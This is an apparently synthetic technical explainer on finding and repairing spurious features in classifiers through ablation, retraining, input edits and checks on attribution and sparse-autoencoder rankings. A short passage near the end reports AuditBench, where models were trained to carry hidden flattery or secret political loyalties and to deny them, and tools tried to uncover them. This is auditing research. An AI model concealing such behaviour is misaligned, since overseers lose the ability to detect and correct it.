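Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix on their photos of spurious features without the class object, 75 for each of 100 features. For each class, their score is the chance that a random test photo of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random photo showing only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column below gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that SpuFix closed.

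| Network | Score before | Score after | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet only | 0.850 | 0.859 | 6% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ViT-B, trained on a larger ImageNet first | 0.917 | 0.925 | 10% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |

The robust ResNet-50 lost 0.6 points of ImageNet accuracy, while the other networks changed by at most 0.1 points. These changes are small, but the repair leaves most of the problem in place, especially in stronger networks.

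The result for the robust ResNet-50 may also be somewhat inflated. The test photos came from the top of a ranking by $\alpha_l$ in that same network, so they are the photos where SpuFix has the most to clip. The other networks have less of this advantage, which may explain part of the difference.

More varied training data helped ViT-B more than SpuFix did. The network scored 0.917 when it trained on the larger ImageNet first and 0.850 when it didn't, and SpuFix raised the lower score by only 0.009. The larger ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. It also has many more photos, though, so the extra classes may not account for the whole improvement.

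### Moving the repair to another network

Finding the spurious components took 13 hours of labeling, and nobody would want to repeat this for every network. SpuFix avoids the extra labeling by looking for the direction in a new network that varies most closely with a known spurious component. For an image $x$ of class $k$, let $\tilde\psi(x)$ be the vector of feature contributions to that class in the new network and $\bar{\tilde\psi}$ its average over the class. The direction is

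$$b_l \propto \sum_{x\in\text{class }k}\big(\tilde\psi(x)-\bar{\tilde\psi}\big)\,\alpha_l(x)$$

scaled to length one. It has the largest possible covariance with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training photos. The only labels required are the class labels that already exist.

In the earlier hummingbird example, the feeder component contributed 3.6 on the quarter of the photos with feeders and −1.2 on the rest. Weighting the photos by these numbers gives the two groups equal and opposite total weight, since 0.25 × 3.6 and 0.75 × 1.2 are both 0.9. The direction this finds is therefore the difference between the new network's average contributions on photos with feeders and on photos without them.

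That makes the transfer simple and fairly robust, but it also puts any other difference between the groups into the direction. If hummingbirds at feeders are usually hovering, for example, the repair could clip some legitimate evidence for hovering birds.

When a class has several spurious components, the matched directions may overlap. To avoid subtracting the shared evidence twice, SpuFix expresses each photo's contributions as a combination of these directions and then clips the positive parts. The transfer worked even on transformers, whose architecture is very different from ResNet-50's.

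### A fix for one image

COAR-Edit and SpuFix use many images to choose features. In the repairs described earlier, Wong and colleagues chose a single feature separately for each misclassified photo and corrected more than a quarter of one network's errors.

This is weak evidence about what caused all those errors, because a narrow error is easy to correct. In the toy classifier, zeroing the wing feature also fixed the bee photo. Shah and colleagues could correct *every* ImageNet validation error with an edit chosen for that photo, so finding such an edit is weak evidence about the error's cause. They could also turn correct answers into errors by ablating the components that supported them.

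The annotator test is better evidence, because people usually saw the suspect feature's pattern in the photo and rarely saw a random feature's. But the same pattern might be harmless in many other photos, and no one counted how often the same feature was to blame. If the 5,673 corrected errors were spread evenly over ResNet-50's 2,048 final features, each feature would account for fewer than three.

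A better test starts with many errors of the same kind, such as all the bee photos that the network misclassifies as hummingbirds. The engineer uses half of them to pick a feature, zeroes it on the other half and on correctly classified photos of both classes, and counts how many predictions become right and how many become wrong. The feature is a plausible general cause if zeroing it corrects most of the errors in the second half, but not if it corrects only the photos used to choose it.

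### When people choose what to remove

The repairs above all need examples that reveal the fault. SHIFT, a method for language models, instead needs only someone who can recognize an irrelevant feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it on a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and accuracy on that data could not show whether the classifier relied on profession or gender.

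SHIFT works as follows:

1. Score the sparse-autoencoder latents by how much zeroing each one would reduce the probability of the correct label, and keep the ones with large effects. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients.
2. Read the texts that activate each latent most strongly, along with the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task.
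3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the original data with those latents still ablated.

The list contained 67 latents, and people judged 55 of them irrelevant. The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal.

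| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing latents by human judgment worked at least as well as choosing them with labels that SHIFT doesn't have. The higher worst-group accuracy with human judgment may come from keeping latents that respond to both gender and profession, which a ranking by gender alone would remove. Ablating neurons worked less well than ablating latents. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, and even ablating the 55 chosen with gender labels left much of the bias.

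Retraining helped a lot, although the training data was as biased as before. With the gender latents ablated, the classifier had little left to learn from except the evidence about professions. Without the ablation, retraining on the same data would not have pushed the classifier to change.

### A simpler fix for the same bias

The results are impressive, but the task may be too easy. The 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that 10 of the 55 latents sit right after the embedding layer, where the model has done little more than look up each token. Ablating those 10 alone gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result of ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group.

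So most of the benefit came from latents for particular words, and removing words doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." from the biased biographies, then training a classifier on an early layer, gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. The comparison is a little uneven because the classifiers read different layers. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

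Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could have revealed it. SHIFT's advantage here is in diagnosis, because once the latents show that gendered words are the problem, editing the text is the easier repair. SHIFT would be more useful for a cue that isn't tied to particular words, but this experiment is weak evidence about such cases.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT that replaces the human judge with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the spurious signal. It therefore needs labels for that signal. The usual measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

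$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on balanced data. For SHIFT without retraining, the profession figures give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86%. On the worst group it is 76%.

The ratio is unreliable when there is little bias to remove. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports trying it on Waterbirds with three image models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. None seemed to have learned the link between birds and backgrounds, so the results were mostly noise. It is worth confirming that a model relies on a spurious correlation before trying to repair it.

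### Removing spurious latents from image models

Results on images have been weaker. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP and looked for latents that were more active on images with the spurious cue than on those without it. They zeroed those latents one layer at a time, tuning the activation threshold on validation images. The figures below are worst-group accuracies for the best layer. On CelebA, the task was to identify gender, with blond hair as the spurious cue.

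| Dataset | Intact | Latents zeroed | Latents zeroed, with up to 4% loss allowed on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

Applying the same rule to CLIP's neurons gained at most 1.1 points on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds, so the autoencoder did help. But the gains in the middle column are small. The reported CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photos, in which case the improvement would be six photos. It is also the best result from 12 layers and several autoencoders, so some of it may be luck. The larger gains in the last column are harder to explain by luck, but they came with worse results for the other groups.

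Joseph and colleagues chose latents by activation rather than contribution, which may be part of the problem. Results on photos with real misleading text fit this explanation. Zeroing 495 latents chosen by activation raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of these photos from 54% to 79%. Shah and colleagues chose components by their effect on the margin and raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photos from the same collection. However, they used a different version of CLIP and split the photos differently, so the ranking method may not explain the whole gap.

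Blaming spurious latents at all can also be a mistake. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes probes built from up to eight latents that did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, pick out the latents that looked spurious, then removed them. The smaller probes should have generalized better if those latents had been the main cause, but they generally didn't. The researchers still suspected that even the sensible latents stopped working properly on the new text, which ablation can't repair.

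### Retraining and correcting the data

An ablation can remove evidence but can't improve the weight of what remains. In the toy classifier, the feeder's weight is higher for "hummingbird" than for "bee" by a difference $w$, currently 1.3. On the bee at the feeder, the other features favor "bee" by 3.0 and the feeder's activation is 2.5, so the network is right if $2.5w < 3.0$. On the mostly hidden hummingbird, the other features favor "bee" by 0.1 and the activation is 1.5, so the network is right if $1.5w > 0.1$.

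| Feeder's weight difference $w$ | Bee at a feeder | Mostly hidden hummingbird |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (intact) | Wrong | Right |
| 0 (ablated) | Right | Wrong |
| Anything from 0.07 to 1.19 | Right | Right |

Ablation skips the whole range of good values. Retraining only the final layer could find one of them with little compute, because the rest of the network stays frozen. *HSFM* (2026) gives the general reason to try this, which is that under spurious correlations, the features often still contain the needed information and the fault lies in how the final layer uses them.

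Retraining works only if the old weight causes errors on the training data, though. If every feeder in the training set appears with a hummingbird, the old weight will still fit the data well. The engineer has to add photos of feeders with other animals, weight the few existing ones more heavily in training, or ablate the feature before retraining, as in SHIFT.

Results on Waterbirds allow a rough comparison of these options. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for standard training and for two methods that emphasize difficult examples without using group labels. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) corrects the data by generating versions of each photo with random backgrounds, then trains with GroupDRO, which concentrates on whichever group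 is doing worst.

| Fix | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.9% |
| Training on the examples with the highest loss (CVaR DRO) | 73.1% |
| Emphasizing examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong (LfF) | 79.1% |
| Ablating 210 filters (COAR-Edit) | 83% |
| Random backgrounds and GroupDRO | 89.6% |
| The same, after teaching the network to ignore the background | 92.5% |

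The figures come from different studies, so differences of a few points mean little, but the comparison is reasonable because COAR-Edit's starting point of 64% is close to the first row. Ablation involves no training, yet it did about as well as some methods that retrain the network. Correcting the data did clearly better. The top figure came from using generated backgrounds after an earlier stage that trained the network to treat all versions of a photo alike, and the backgrounds worked less well without that stage.

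Shah and colleagues used ablation mainly to test whether their scores identify components that matter. They don't present it as the best way to edit a network, and they suggest combining the scores with methods that adjust weights more finely.

### Keeping the ablation or using it as a guide

Leaving an ablation in a deployed network is easiest to justify when the feature has no legitimate use, such as one that responds to a planted trigger. Removing it does almost no harm, and nobody wants the network to relearn it. An ablation is also a sensible stopgap when the training data is unavailable or retraining would take too long. It is easy to undo, and class-specific clipping like SpuFix limits the damage if the diagnosis is wrong.

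For a feature like the feeder, which is misleading on some photos and helpful on others, ablation makes more sense as an experiment. If it corrects unseen errors of the same kind, it shows what the training data lacks. Wong and colleagues describe an error on maracas that seemed to involve a feature for red tips. A designer could respond by adding photos of maracas without red tips. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest sorting a class's training photos by the spurious component so that people can find those to discard or give less weight. They considered this too much work for all the affected ImageNet classes, but it would be manageable for one or two.

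An ablated copy can also guide training. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) masked 0.01% of a network's neurons and trained the full network by contrasting it with the masked copy. Compared with standard training, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by about 17% on Waterbirds and 11% on CelebA, and the final network kept all its neurons.

An engineer who retrains a network after an ablation has to decide whether to keep the ablation in place during training. If the training data is still biased, the ablation has to stay, or the network can learn to rely on the old cue again. If the data has been corrected, it is usually better to restore the feature first, because the network can learn from the new examples when to rely on it. If retraining also changes the earlier layers, the old list of features may no longer describe the network,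 and the engineer will have to rank the new network's features before removing any more.

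## Checking that the diagnosis is right

An engineer needs to know what the experiment has established before keeping an ablation or collecting new training data. The result "zeroing the feeder feature fixed the bee photos" can support three different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network is sensitive to this feature | Ablating it changes the output more than ablating random features does, on images that played no part in choosing it |
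| This feature causes the fault | Ablating it corrects most unseen errors of the same kind, and adding its cue to other photos produces the error |
| The feature means what its label says | It is active on unusual examples of the named thing and inactive on lookalikes |

In the toy classifier, the network was sensitive to the wing feature, but that feature didn't cause the error. A feature can also cause the error and have the wrong label. Suppose the "feeder" feature actually responds to red plastic. Zeroing it would still correct the bee photos, but adding training photos of bees on glass feeders wouldn't fix the fault. A wrong label therefore does the most harm when the repair depends on the label, as it does when people correct the training data.

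### Planted faults

Nobody knows the true cause of a real fault for certain, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Researchers therefore plant a fault and test whether the method identifies it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the network's weights, or the images the network is given in use.

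The 15 tested methods score the pixels of an image, not the network's internal features, and display the scores as a heatmap. Some use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. Guided backpropagation and similar methods change the rules for passing a signal backward through the network.

| Planted bug | Set-up | Result |
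|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Every bird in front of sky, every dog in front of bamboo | Most heatmaps highlighted the background |
| Mislabeled examples | Wrong labels on 10% of bird and dog training photos | Heatmaps looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged weights | Random values in place of VGG-16's trained weights, from the top layer down | Heatmaps from several modified-backpropagation methods hardly changed |
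| Unfamiliar images | Pictures of clothing, shown to networks trained on other things | Heatmaps often resembled those from a network trained on clothing |

The network with the spurious background told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had certainly learned the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues scored the heatmaps with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. When they compared each method's heatmaps with a mask covering only the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

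Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, but that mask was weighted by the method's own heatmap of the background alone, so a high score mainly means that adding an animal left the background's part of the heatmap unchanged. A method that drew similar heatmaps for every network could also score well.

For mislabeled examples, heatmaps from networks trained with the right label and the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and the network uses the part of the image showing the bird whether the image is labeled "bird" or "dog".

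The clothing test shows that comparing heatmaps by eye can mislead. Plain-gradient heatmaps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one with a spurious background, and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. People rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. For the model with the spurious background, most people noticed that the heatmap highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model.

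Heatmaps helped somewhat, but people relied mostly on predictions when those were visibly wrong. A spurious feature can produce correct predictions on every photo a tester sees. Many people also know something about dog breeds, and testers might have relied more on the heatmaps with an unfamiliar subject.

### Cues nobody suspects

In the background test, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur in X-rays and dog photos, always in the same class. They then confirmed that each network relied on its cue by computing

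$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{network answers } k \text{ on } x^{+}\ \big|\ \text{it did not answer } k \text{ on } x\big)$$

where $k$ is the class with the cue and $x^{+}$ is image $x$ with the cue added. They counted a network as spurious if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue.

On hand X-rays with a tag, plain gradient heatmaps from the spurious network scored 0.65 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. Heatmaps from the normal network scored 0.56, although the tag hardly affected its answers. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

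In a study of 200 people, some were warned about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 out of 5 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The warning changed the result only for people using TCAV, which measures how a prediction responds to a concept the user supplies. Their median fell to 2, the only clear rejection. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious signal is unknown.

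### What carries over to internal features

Some of these failures are specific to heatmaps. A heatmap can show where the evidence is, but not which property of that region matters, so it is poorly suited to showing that a network relies on blur. An internal feature can respond to blur itself. At the final layer, a feature's contribution includes the class's weight, so a ranking by contribution depends on that layer, whereas guided backpropagation can be insensitive to it.

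Rankings by activation or class selectivity can stay the same when the later layers' weights change, since they don't use those weights. You can quickly test any score for this weakness by resetting those layers to random values and checking whether the ranking changes.

The results on people probably carry over best to feature rankings, because someone who looks at a feature's top images and decides that it means "feeder" is making much the same judgment as someone reading a heatmap. TCAV is the closest of the tested methods to a feature ranking because it works with directions in activation space, so its better result is mildly encouraging. But TCAV tests a concept that the user supplies, whereas a ranking is supposed to suggest one. The study didn't test whether people would recognize an unfamiliar cue from a ranked list.

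### Changing the input

The most direct check on a suspected cue is to add it to real inputs, or remove it, and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. The spurious score measures this effect for images. If adding a feeder to 100 photos that the network doesn't classify as "hummingbird" makes it predict "hummingbird" on 60 of them, the score is 0.6. Adding a flowerpot of the same size to the same photos would show how much of the effect comes from pasting in any object.

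This check can also compare two models, because both accept the same edited inputs. Wong and colleagues used it on the comment classifier whose final layer they had refitted to be sparse. When they appended "christianity" to toxic comments, the sparse model misclassified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, and the original misclassified 62.2%. This is good evidence that refitting hadn't created the fault.

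The exact percentages are hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues chose comments that the *sparse* model had correctly labeled toxic, so the original model might have classified some of them as non-toxic even before the edit. The three examples they print started with scores of 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06. If many comments were this close, a small shift would flip most of them. Reporting the average change in score and the effect of appending a neutral word would make the result clearer.

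Findings from a refitted layer don't always transfer to the original model. When Wong and colleagues edited a chain-link fence or water into photos, the sparse ImageNet model consistently changed its prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", but the original model did so only in some cases.

A correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it, and input edits can separate the two. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradictions. They had a language model propose such patterns as short programs that return true or false, and kept ones whose association with a label held up on separate data. Another model then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and they measured the average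 change in the probability of the associated label:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac1n\sum_{i}\big[p(y\mid x_i^{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x_i)\big]$$

A clearly negative value means the classifier had been using the pattern. BERT used 9 of the 10 patterns, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same examples, used only 6. By default, though, each edit removed all the verified patterns in an example, so the value for one pattern could include the effect of another.

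For generative models, the edit can be very small. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what the code did with them. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 answers.

Editing the input and ablating the feature on the same errors gives more information about the diagnosis than doing either alone, because the edit tests the role of the cue and the ablation tests the role of the feature.

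| Removing the cue from the input | Ablating the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error | Corrects the error | The feature carries the cue, as diagnosed |
| Corrects the error | Doesn't | Other features also carry the cue, or later layers compensate |
| Doesn't | Corrects the error | The label is wrong, or the error was so narrow that many ablations would fix it |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | The diagnosis has no support |

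A stricter test removes the cue but holds the feature at its original value. In the toy classifier, editing the feeder out of the bee photo changes the gap between "hummingbird" and "bee" from 0.25 to −3.00. Making the same edit while holding the feeder feature at 2.5 brings the gap back to 0.25. If the error returns, the feature is enough to produce the cue's effect.

### Testing the label

Edits to the input can also test what a feature responds to, if you measure the feature's activation instead of the prediction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning text and other text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This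 activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

For latents that passed, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated it. Ma and colleagues found no latent that passed every test. Their standard was strict, since a feature that truly tracks reasoning might also respond somewhat to the word "therefore".

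They suggest that the SAE's penalty on large activations is partly to blame. In their simplified model, an activation vector is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning signal, spread randomly over many other directions. Suppose both parts have an average squared size of 1, the rest covers 100 directions, and the penalty shrinks every coordinate toward zero by 0.2. The cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates are typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero, and only about 1% of their combined squared size survives. The SAE keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning.

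An ablation result can still be valid if the feature was mislabeled. A latent for "wait" might still cause a fault, but it should be labeled "wait". The equivalent test for the feeder feature would use glass feeders and red toys, because photos of typical red feeders can't show whether the feature responds to feeders or to the color red.

### Repeating the ranking

A diagnosis may also depend on choices made without much thought. Engineers can test this by varying one choice at a time and checking whether the ranking of features changes, but the meaning of a different ranking depends on which choice they varied.

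Start with the examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts used to find important connections in three language models. They measured the overlap between two lists by the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average was 0.56, which for two lists of 20 items would mean sharing about 14. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 18 of 20 items shared, over at least 100 resamples before calling a result stable.

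If the list changes with the sample, there may be too few examples, and adding more should help. The errors may also have several causes, in which case splitting the target set makes more sense. For language models, the new sample should include different wordings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that changing the prompt template often changes which components seem important.

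The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of them. The problem may be less serious than this suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing under another seed. Removing latents that nearly always reappeared did much more damage to the model's predictions than removing four times as many that almost never reappeared.

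Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE, so they weren't just noise. Different seeds divided that region differently. When a suspect latent disappears after retraining the SAE, its direction still exists in the network, and the earlier ablation result still stands. But the disappearance is a reason to stop treating that latent as a natural unit and to try ablating the group of latents around it.

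Retraining the network is another way to check the diagnosis. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions but differ in which features matter, so two networks can have different rankings without either being wrong. A list of features to ablate therefore applies only to the network it was made for. If the same cue causes the same fault in every retrained copy, the training data is the likely source, and correcting the data is probably a better repair than ablation.

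When two attribution methods disagree, they may be measuring different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends first checking that both score the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines and other settings. For the redundant feeder pair, the disagreement between leave-one-out and integrated gradients is a useful sign that one feeder backs up the other.

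On one task, Méloux and colleagues changed the settings of a gradient method and got two lists, of 10 and 28 connections, with an overlap of only 0.09. The two lists reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%, so neither can be the only explanation, even though each would look convincing alone. An explanation that is stable under one method may also be less stable under another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that stability varied by 1.3% between methods for one image classifier, DenseNet201, but worsened by 17.3% for another, InceptionV3.

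Finding out whether two ablation methods give different results requires testing the difference between their effects. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points with zero ablation and by 6 with mean ablation, each with a standard error of 4. Only the 10-point drop is statistically significant, but the 4-point difference between the drops is not, since its standard error is about 5.7 if the errors are independent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a case where an effect was significant with resampling but not with zero or mean ablation, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference. If the difference between zero and mean ablation is real, the feature's average value probably matters.

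### Whether the tools beat looking at the errors

Researchers have recently tested interpretability tools on language models with planted faults, comparing what an investigator can learn with and without the tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that each used one to four of ten input fields. An automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

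The table covers models that did not explain their rule. F1 measures how well the investigator identified the fields in the rule, with 100 for a perfect answer.

| Information used | Accuracy | Fields identified (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| With gradient scores | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4 |
| With SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2 |
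| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2 |
| Vote among simple rules that fit the ten decisions | 77.1% | 68.0 |

Gradient methods helped, especially in identifying the right fields, the task closest to finding a suspect feature. SAE latents added almost nothing. The method in the last row needed no access to the model's internals, yet its accuracy was close to that of gradient scores. However, it relied on knowing the form of the rule, which nobody knows for a real fault. When Zhong and colleagues trained the models to explain their rules honestly, reading those explanations gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any method that used the models' internals.

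In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours such as flattery and secret political loyalties in 56 larger models and trained the models not to admit them. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall. In one case they raised detection from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two prompting tools reached 15.

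Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Good results on one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to results on natural ones. The spurious background from 2020 was also unusually easy to find because it appeared in every training photo, while most of ImageNet's hummingbird photos have no feeder.

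Karvonen and colleagues used faults that models already had instead of planting them. A second model read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. SAE latents and two other tools that describe activations in words did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but almost never that the cue caused the behaviour.

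These results suggest that reading descriptions of active latents is a poor way to find a fault. They are much weaker evidence against ranking latents and then ablating them, which none of the three studies tested. The SAEs in *Pando* and *AuditBench* also predated the training that planted the faults, so they may have lacked latents for those faults. Still, reading the errors and editing a few inputs takes little effort, so it makes sense to do that before examining a network's internals.

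### A checklist for reviewers

1. Decide whether the evidence supports sensitivity, cause or meaning, and reject any conclusion that goes further.
2. Read a sample of the errors. If the cause is obvious from them, the internal analysis needs to add something, such as a better repair.
3. Confirm that the engineer chose the features on one set of examples, measured the effect on another, and compared it with ablating random features.
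4. Look for edits that add the suspected cue and edits that remove it, with a neutral edit as a control.
5. Look for attempts to prove the label wrong, using lookalikes and unusual examples. A page of top-activating images isn't enough.
6. Check whether the main suspects survive a new sample of examples, a second attribution method and a second ablation method, and for SAE latents a new seed.
7. If the finding comes from a refitted layer or a different network, ask for a test on the deployed one.
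8. Read the results for every class or group, including those that got worse.
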